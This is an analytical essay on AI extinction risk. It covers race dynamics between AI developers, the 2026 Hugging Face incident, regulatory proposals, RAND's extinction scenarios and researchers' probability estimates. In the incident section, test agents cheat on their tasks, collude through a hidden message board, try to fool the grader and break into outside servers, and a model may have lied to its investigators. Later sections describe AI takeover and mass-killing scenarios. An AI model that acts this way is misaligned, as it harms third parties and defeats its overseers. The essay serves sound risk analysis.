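Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, since with any more the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions. Less enmity between teams allows more safety. If enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.6.

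Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If µ is 10, so that capability matters much more than precautions, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

AI companies publish benchmark scores and can try one another's products, so their situation is closest to the last row of the table. But the model assumes that one winner gets everything and that every precaution slows a team down. Real companies can share a market, and some precautions make a product easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues also do not specify what a disaster would be, so their percentages are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

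### When each company thinks it is the safer one

Companies might race even if they cared only about avoiding disaster. Suppose a company expects a 30% chance of disaster if its rival builds a powerful AI first, 20% if it does so itself, and 5% if both wait for better safety methods. The rival has the same beliefs with the roles reversed. If the company thinks the rival will wait with probability *p*, the risk from waiting is

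0.05*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*).

This is below 20% only if *p* is above 40%. If neither trusts the other that much, both go ahead, although both would prefer that everyone waited.

Trust is harder to establish with more rivals. If a company thought each of five rivals was 80% likely to wait, independently of the others, it would put the chance of all five waiting at only 33%, so it would go ahead. Profit also makes waiting harder. If the company would accept an extra 10 percentage points of risk to be first, then even with a single rival, it would wait only if it were more than 80% sure that the rival would too.

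Two companies can keep racing because each sincerely believes it is the more careful one, though they can't both be right. If each instead thought the risk was 20% no matter who built the AI first, waiting would never be more dangerous than going ahead, so a company that cared only about safety would wait.

### Governments that fear defeat

Military competition could lead to even greater risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a scenario in which leaders think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while refraining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. It suggests that rational leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid near-certain defeat.

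Suppose leaders value victory at 1 and extinction at 0, and automation guarantees victory if the AI stays under control. If the risk of losing control and going extinct is 10%, automating is worth 0.9. If refraining leaves a 1% chance of victory, it is worth 0.01 plus 0.99 times the value of defeat, so leaders automate unless they consider defeat about 90% as good as victory. But the other side can reason the same way. If both automate, neither gains much of an advantage, and two independent 10% risks combine to give a 19% chance of catastrophe.

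The Cold War is good evidence that governments will take enormous risks to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues report that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But the United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties limiting their arsenals, so even bitter rivals can sometimes agree to slow down.

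### Deaths that no AI wanted

If hurried developers and armies lose control of what they have built, people could die without any AI having a reason to kill them. An accident in an automated laboratory might release a deadly pathogen. Someone might also misuse AI deliberately. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to end the world but didn't have the means. Competition makes misuse more likely if companies release powerful systems before they have good safeguards, because such a group may be able to get what it needs from the least careful developer.

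Critch and Tsimerman describe a third possibility, in which automated defenses escalate a conflict. In their scenario, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so governments trade less and value peace with their neighbors less. They station millions of drones along their borders. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack automatically if anyone crosses fixed "red lines". The counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses another red line and triggers a bigger response. Leaders struggle to reverse the process, and trying makes them look weak to voters. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

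Whether the exchange escalates or dies out depends on the strength of each response. If each counterattack does 1.5 times as much damage as the attack before it, the twentieth does more than 3,000 times as much as the original incident. If each does only 0.8 times as much, the total damage, including that of the first attack, is at most five times the damage of the first attack alone.

Automated systems have already produced spirals like this in finance. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but deaths in a war would be permanent. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a possible nuclear war by judging it a false alarm. A drone with a fixed red line leaves no time for a person to make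 such a judgment.

Critch and Tsimerman classify their scenario as intentional killing because governments meant the drones to kill some people. But nobody meant to kill everyone, and the drones need no goals beyond following their instructions. The story is weakest where the war spreads to the whole world, since people far from any border would not have crossed a red line.

### The Hugging Face break-in

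In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer lost control of a large group of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. It was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. But the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

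Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI used to store software, and about 1,200 of them began doing so. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and thought the grader would also check how they got the codes, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

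They were wrong about the grader. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the test checked only the code, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents influenced one another a great deal. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run code on another company's servers, but went ahead when a second agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which doesn't fit the idea that every AI will put its own success first.

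The test was unusual because the agents' job was to hack, many of their tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had turned off some of its normal safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore weak evidence about everyday use, but much stronger evidence that many agents working together can achieve things that none of them could alone, and can do so for days before anyone stops them.

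### How the oversight failed

In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and getting unauthorized internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how important this was. They rebuilt the storage system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19.

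OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that the failure was partly organizational, and so easier to fix than a failure of the monitoring technology. But OpenAI was checking the monitors against a case it had already studied, after improving them with hindsight.

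The attack was also difficult to investigate. The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, too many for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The model made errors they didn't catch for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt expects future investigations to be harder. Cotra was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

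OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It attributed the agents' behavior partly to training that had rewarded cheating, and partly to their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. It paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Its staff now have 30 minutes to show that one of the most serious alerts is false before they are expected to pause the activity.

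A leading company can therefore stop part of its work despite the competition. But OpenAI did so after an incident, which would be too late if the first serious incident were irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

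### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considered the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

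The effect on safety may be much smaller. In a response published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This may be partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals are still training models. However, the delay could help in ways this estimate leaves out. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with over 100 more to follow.

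Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. The post still accepts that the company moved the date, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

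Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a similar study could finish within 90 days but not within 14. Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments and has not made them permanent commitments.

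Many critics think Anthropic is making the danger worse. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also object that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

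Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company at the front of the field can start a "race to the top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

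Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so, and that its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". OpenAI did follow Anthropic in inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company, which gives Amodei's view some support. But hosting evaluators barely reduces a company's lead, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a long delay.

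### Outside evaluators and proposed laws

If embedded evaluators confirmed that a rival had stopped training, a company might trust the rival enough to wait too. Their reports need not increase the danger in the way Armstrong and his co-authors describe, because evaluators can report on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators are getting less access than companies first promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator who found a serious problem could only report it and hope that someone with the power to stop the training would do so.

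Governments could have the power to make developers stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that the executive who proposes to set the pace runs the company currently leading the race. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. None is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

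- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Amodei feared that agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

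*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to act. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against irreversible harm. Even if this argument is right, a government that feared losing the race might ignore its duty.

### What stopping would give up

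Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

But this consideration doesn't outweigh even a small risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even on the very generous assumption that AI could prevent all of these deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and that is without counting future generations. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

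His argument about rivals is harder to answer. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone stopped for a year, they might lose their lead and leave the most important decisions to developers they trust less. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips.

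Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it.

A Chinese company could make the same argument about American ones, so both sides would accept a pause only if each could check that the other had stopped. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But neither government could use the hotline to find out whether the other was secretly training a new model.

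## What it would take for any of these to end in extinction

Developers might not stop in time, but how much that matters depends partly on whether AI could kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines this question. Its authors work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy.

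### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

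They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the research in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) and cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. He also thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

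According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team found pandemics harder to dismiss. It couldn't determine whether one was likely to cause extinction, but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them later in some other way.

The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But they concluded that someone who deliberately released much more powerful greenhouse gases could make all of Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and said it could falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI might help cause it.

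They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

An AI that lacked any one of these four would fail to cause extinction. The last is a serious problem for present systems, because the infrastructure they run on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

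These findings are evidence about what Sienicki and Sienicki call *Q*, the chance that humanity avoids extinction once a hazardous process has begun. They don't give a probability of extinction, and they cover only three known hazards. The team also accepted that an adversary might combine several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone.

### Why a few thousand survivors might be enough

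A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be far worse than any in history. But in a world of 8.2 billion people, it would leave

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity.

Estimates of the minimum number vary widely. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi in which a group could reasonably survive if it began with more than 98 people. Conservation biologists' stricter criteria would require a population of 250 to 500 to avoid inbreeding and 2,500 to 5,000 to stay genetically adaptable, according to The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth*.

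Part of the disagreement is about what the survivors would face. *World ships* (2020), a study of spacecraft that would carry people for many generations, explains that Marin wanted the smallest possible crew because every extra passenger adds to the cost. Smith, another researcher, recommended thousands because he expected a catastrophe eventually, and a crew in space would have nowhere to go.

Survivors on Earth would probably live in many separate places, which would protect the species even if each group had poor prospects. Suppose 800,000 people survive in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out for reasons that don't affect the others. The chance that every group dies out is

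0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000.

In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez used calculations like this to study whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely with 800,000 survivors, partly because leftover food and tools would give people time to learn how to farm and fish. In Rodriguez's estimates, extinction became more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

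These estimates are rough, and they leave out any second catastrophe. RAND's team thought a population large enough to recover might still have a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. The calculation also assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 10% chance that the whole planet becomes too hot to live on, the chance of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. The assumption would also fail if an AI systematically searched for survivors.

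### What each explanation would need

RAND's team didn't compare the three explanations for extinction. Applying their four requirements to each one suggests that the explanations have different weaknesses.

| RAND's requirement | AI that fears humans | AI that uses up resources | Uncontrolled development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | Yes, and the aim has to outlast the danger from humans | No | No, if the damage is lasting and reaches everyone |
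| Control of physical systems | Yes | Yes, including most of a planet's industry | Depends on what goes wrong |
| Ability to deceive people | Until they can't stop it | Until they can't stop it | No |
| Ability to operate without people | Yes | Yes | Only if the machines themselves must keep causing harm |

An AI that fears humans only needs to disarm them. Its reason to kill them is strongest while they control armies, power grids and chip factories, and weakens as they lose that control. Once the survivors have almost no chance of stopping it, the AI would lose more by hunting for them in every mountain valley and on every remote island than by leaving them alive.

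The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, made a related point against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that took control in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a good reason to think disempowerment is much easier to bring about than the outcome RAND studied. But an AI that had already won would need a further reason to kill the people it ruled.

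Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which an AI trying to avoid being switched off gets help from a more capable system. Together they seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots, then win a global war with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable until robots can run the economy without people, and then begin turning living things, including humans, into fuel and building materials. The extinction in this scenario results from competition for resources, although the takeover began as self-protection.

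Resource use can keep harming survivors after they are no longer a threat. Suppose an expanding machine economy halves the number of people Earth can feed every five years. After 21 halvings, or 105 years, a planet that once fed eight billion could feed fewer than 4,000. The same process would reach the last communities without anyone having to look for them.

This seems to conflict with RAND's conclusion that extinction is not plausible unless an actor seeks it. The team argued that nobody could heat the planet enough by accident, since they would have to hide the work from human observers. That is convincing as long as people can stop the work. After a takeover, an AI would not need to hide anything, and waste heat from industry could make Earth unlivable even if nobody intended it. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise mentions an AI that changes the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent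 to human survival.

Sheltering a few thousand people would take very little land and energy, so AIs' use of resources would cause extinction only if the AIs were almost completely indifferent to those people, or competed so intensely that none could spare even that much.

Uncontrolled development involves no goal of killing every survivor. An accident in an automated laboratory might start a terrible pandemic, but nothing would then seek out the communities that had isolated themselves. A war between automated armies would probably end when the machines ran out of power, ammunition or targets. To cause extinction, a loss of control would have to do lasting damage everywhere, or leave behind AI systems that had their own reason to keep killing people.

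AI could also help people who wanted everyone dead, but such people are rarer than they might appear. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that even the Aum Shinrikyo cult intended to spare its own several thousand members. By most of the estimates above, that many people would be enough to repopulate the Earth.

Very fast research might make lasting damage more likely by producing technologies that nobody understands well enough to use safely. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that don't exist yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. Such technologies may be the most plausible way for uncontrolled development to cause extinction on its own, but they are also the hardest to assess because nobody can say what they would be.

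### Whether survivors could build a rival AI

The argument that an AI's fear would fade assumes that human survivors would stay weak. Soares's point about rival AIs challenges this assumption, because the survivors' descendants might build another superintelligence.

Survivors would probably need a long time to recover. If 5,000 people increased by 0.5% a year, which is fast for a population without modern medicine, they would take about 1,500 years to reach ten million. They might have old books and machines to learn from, but they would still have to rebuild mines, power stations and chip factories, all of which an AI could easily see.

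They would also be much easier to watch than humanity is today. At 100 watts per person, monitoring 800,000 people would take about four millionths of the energy the world economy uses now.

Even so, small failures in the monitoring could add up over a long time. If survivors had a one-in-1,000 chance per century of secretly building a rival, they would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 years. An AI with plans for the distant future might kill them to remove this risk. But it could instead destroy each new chip factory as it appeared, and after a few thousand years of progress it might have little to fear from a newly built rival.

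### Physical and social obstacles

Some critics doubt that an AI would ever get far enough to cause extinction. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argued in September 2026 that the paperclip example confuses intelligence with power. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he writes that an AI would need planning permission to cover the planet with factories, that interest groups would take it to court, and that activists would block the bulldozers. He notes that people are already resisting the spread of data centers.

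These obstacles matter most for an AI that still works through companies and governments. They could slow a machine economy that was gradually taking over farmland, for example, and give people time to change course. They would do little against an AI that had already seized power, which wouldn't need permission. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI might use the media to manipulate people's beliefs so that they didn't resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed.

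Walsh thinks it most likely that people would destroy themselves after AI had taken their jobs, spread misinformation and damaged their relationships. Society might then break down until it could no longer support human life "at any scale". Extinction is harder to imagine than such a breakdown. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could probably keep feeding themselves without a functioning state or economy.

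Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, emphasize that AI depends on people. They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI was doing none of these in 2023. They expect a superintelligence to protect humanity because people supply its energy, chips and networks, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. In their view, it could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and each step toward that would give people a chance to intervene.

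This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against mass death. An AI that needed a few million technicians would have no practical reason to keep the other eight billion people alive. The technicians would also lose their protection once robots could do their work.

Richards and colleagues expected robotics to develop much more slowly than AI, but a later RAND paper warns that millions of robots may need only a software update to serve as the bodies of hostile AI systems. It also predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings and suggests that existing safety practices could reduce the danger.

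People who take the risk more seriously often reply that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacle humans can think of. The Existential Risk Observatory complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that its researchers were trying to predict something much smarter than themselves. Walsh finds this kind of argument annoying and compares it to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. One reader of the Observatory's post objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy RAND had missed.

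A team of three people can't have thought of everything, so their failure to find a reliable method is only modest evidence that none exists. But even if unknown methods exist, they might not work on people in every part of the world, and unknown technologies might also help people survive. The case for extinction is easier to assess when it relies on known physics, as the waste-heat argument does.

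## How researchers rank and combine the three explanations

Researchers can use known physics to show that an AI-run industry could make Earth unlivable, but not whether this is more likely to cause extinction than an AI's fear of humans. They have still tried to compare the causes, though few group them under these three explanations.

### How four taxonomies sort the causes

Critch and Tsimerman classify scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. One category covers unintentional killing, and four cover intentional killing by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals and by AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. Killing counts as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some people, as in the drone war, much as a court may treat bystanders' deaths as murder if the killer meant to murder one person.

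This method puts resource competition in two categories. The story in which machines crowd out farms counts as unintentional, while the one in which AI systems turn the survivors into fuel counts as killing by AI. The second story also involves fear, since its AI begins by trying to avoid being switched off. The scenarios for institutions and individuals depend on human motives. In one, a robotics company at war with governments kills most of humanity. In the other, people who have rehearsed mass killing in simulated worlds carry it out in the real world.

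Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers by source into malicious use, competition between developers, failures inside organizations, and rogue AI. Sienicki and Sienicki use nearly the same four categories, which they describe as different ways a failure can begin. They treat the gap between AI's capabilities and people's control over it as relevant to all four, and give no probabilities.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sorts its arguments by line of reasoning. The first is that people will build highly competent AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare. Fear of humans and competition for resources would both fit under this argument, but neither has its own entry. Two entries cover loss of control. In one, people hand over most decisions to AI because it makes better decisions than they do, and in the other, events move too fast for people to make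 meaningful choices.

| Taxonomy | Fear of humans | Competition for resources | Uncontrolled development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman | Killing by AI | Unintentional killing or killing by AI | Background to most scenarios, with no category of its own |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | Rogue AI | Competition, organizational failures and rogue AI |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Misaligned AI | Misaligned AI | A gap that affects every category |
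| AI Impacts | Competent agents with bad goals | Competent agents with bad goals | Separate arguments about delegation, speed and competition |

None of these taxonomies has a separate category for fear of humans, and all of them include people using AI to do harm, which the three explanations leave out. Merging fear with resource competition makes sense for prevention, since an AI with the right goals would have neither reason to kill people. But merging them hides a difference that matters for extinction, because an AI's fear should fade as people lose power, while its need for land and energy may not.

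The number of entries in a taxonomy doesn't show how likely any outcome is. AI Impacts warns that its arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms. One argument, for example, compares AI to a second intelligent species that will dominate people as people dominate other animals. This could happen through fear of humans, competition for resources or both. As a counterexample, AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them.

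### Greenblatt's probabilities

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for the separate causes. If misaligned AI systems take over, he estimates about a 25% chance that everyone dies within 300 years as a result. He expects that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Competition for resources |
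| The takeover itself, including killing people to keep power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Mostly fear of humans |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | Neither |

The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, so the total is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.04 ≈ 0.23,

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51% of the population.

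The figure for industrial expansion comes from guesses about whether an AI would spare people at very little loss to itself. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motivation to do so, and an 80% chance that a slight motivation would be enough. Multiplying these gives roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from the expansion. He then adjusts this slightly because the AI might care about people a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

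One reader of the notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance of even a slight motivation at no more than 10% to 15%. At 15%, the same multiplication gives people a 12% chance of being safe, so industrial expansion would kill most of them in nearly nine out of ten takeovers. Both estimates rank resource competition first, but extinction is fairly unlikely under the earlier estimate and could be the usual result under the reader's. No experiment has measured the chance of such a motivation, and Greenblatt calls the whole topic very speculative.

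His figures can't show how uncontrolled development ranks against the other two explanations, because he assumes from the start that people have lost control. They also don't cover extinction without a takeover, such as from a war between automated armies.

### Christiano's ranking and Soares's two reasons

In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano ranked conflict between powerful AI systems first. He ranked weak AIs that kill in order to win, and AIs with some preference that conflicts with human survival, below that. He ranked last an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them as a side effect of taking resources.

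Christiano and Greenblatt disagree less than their reversed rankings suggest, because they classify some of the same deaths differently. If several AIs race to build factories and ruin the climate in the process, Greenblatt counts the deaths under industrial expansion, while Christiano counts them under conflict. Their overall estimates are also similar, with Christiano putting the chance that a takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%.

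Soares called human deaths "overdetermined" because he thought the value of people's resources and the danger of a rival AI were each enough reason for an AI to kill everyone. If he is right, removing one reason would not prevent the deaths. But both arguments assume that the AI does not care about people at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI would care enough about people to accept small losses for their sake, and that sparing them would mean only small losses on both counts. Then neither reason would lead that AI to kill people, and adding more reasons of the same kind could not raise the chance of extinction above 70%.

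### Would people fight back?

Greenblatt's estimates allow a substantial probability that a large fraction of humanity dies and the rest survive. Levin argued in a 2026 response that such outcomes are unlikely because people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

Levin adds that societies often limit the damage from a disaster until their defenses fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Hospitals keep most patients alive in a pandemic until they have too many, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also compares a conflict with AI to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

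| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |

These figures, unlike Greenblatt's, include futures without an AI takeover. Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity in expectation. This follows if the last two rows contain all the takeovers, 37% in total, and outcomes in the middle row kill half of humanity on average: (0.29 + 0.04) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

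The argument is a good reason to expect fewer intermediate outcomes than Greenblatt does, but a weaker reason to expect extinction. People live on every continent and would face different dangers at different times, unlike passengers in a crashing airliner, who all hit the ground together. Defeating every army would also leave many survivors who could no longer threaten anyone. Levin's last row includes some of these survivors, so the 29% estimate covers more than extinction.

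Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully calculate what it would lose by sparing people. Levin says that when current models defy humans, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence might likewise kill people even if doing so was risky and wasteful. This would weaken every argument that relies on the AI's self-interest, including the one that it would have no reason to hunt down harmless survivors.

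### How the explanations reinforce one another

If Levin is right about resistance, competition for resources can create the fear that leads an AI to attack. Suppose an AI thinks people have a 0.1% chance of stopping its task if it leaves them alone. It expects an attack to succeed 99% of the time and to use up 1% of the task's value. Leaving people alone is worth 0.999 and attacking about 0.98, so it doesn't attack. Then its factories begin to ruin harvests, people resist, and their chance of stopping it rises to 5%. Leaving them alone is now worth only 0.95, so attacking is better. It could instead calm people by slowing its factories, which would be the best choice if the delay reduced the task's value by less than about 2%.

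One participant in an online discussion of AI threats argued that deliberate conflict is most likely when the weaker side is strong enough to resist. The participant gave the example of a logging company that wants timber and has no quarrel with orangutans. If orangutans attacked a logging camp, the loggers would probably shoot them. By the same reasoning, if AI were vastly more powerful than people, people would be more likely to die as a side effect of its actions.

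Comparing humans facing AI to orangutans facing loggers supports a prediction of violence better than one of extinction. Loggers shoot the animals that attack them, but don't search other forests for the rest. People did deliberately eradicate the smallpox virus, but it would have kept killing them as long as it circulated anywhere, whereas a few isolated villages would have no means of harming an AI. People might also be able to negotiate with AI, build a rival AI and influence what AI cares about, while orangutans can't do the equivalent with loggers. Of these three options, only building a rival would give an AI another reason to kill people.

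Fast development makes a peaceful settlement between humans and an AI harder, because it leaves less time to adjust the terms. If the AI's chance of winning a war against humanity rises from 20% to 90% in ten weeks rather than ten years, governments may not even have time to agree on what to offer. Developers would also have less time to find out whether the AI had learned to care about people.

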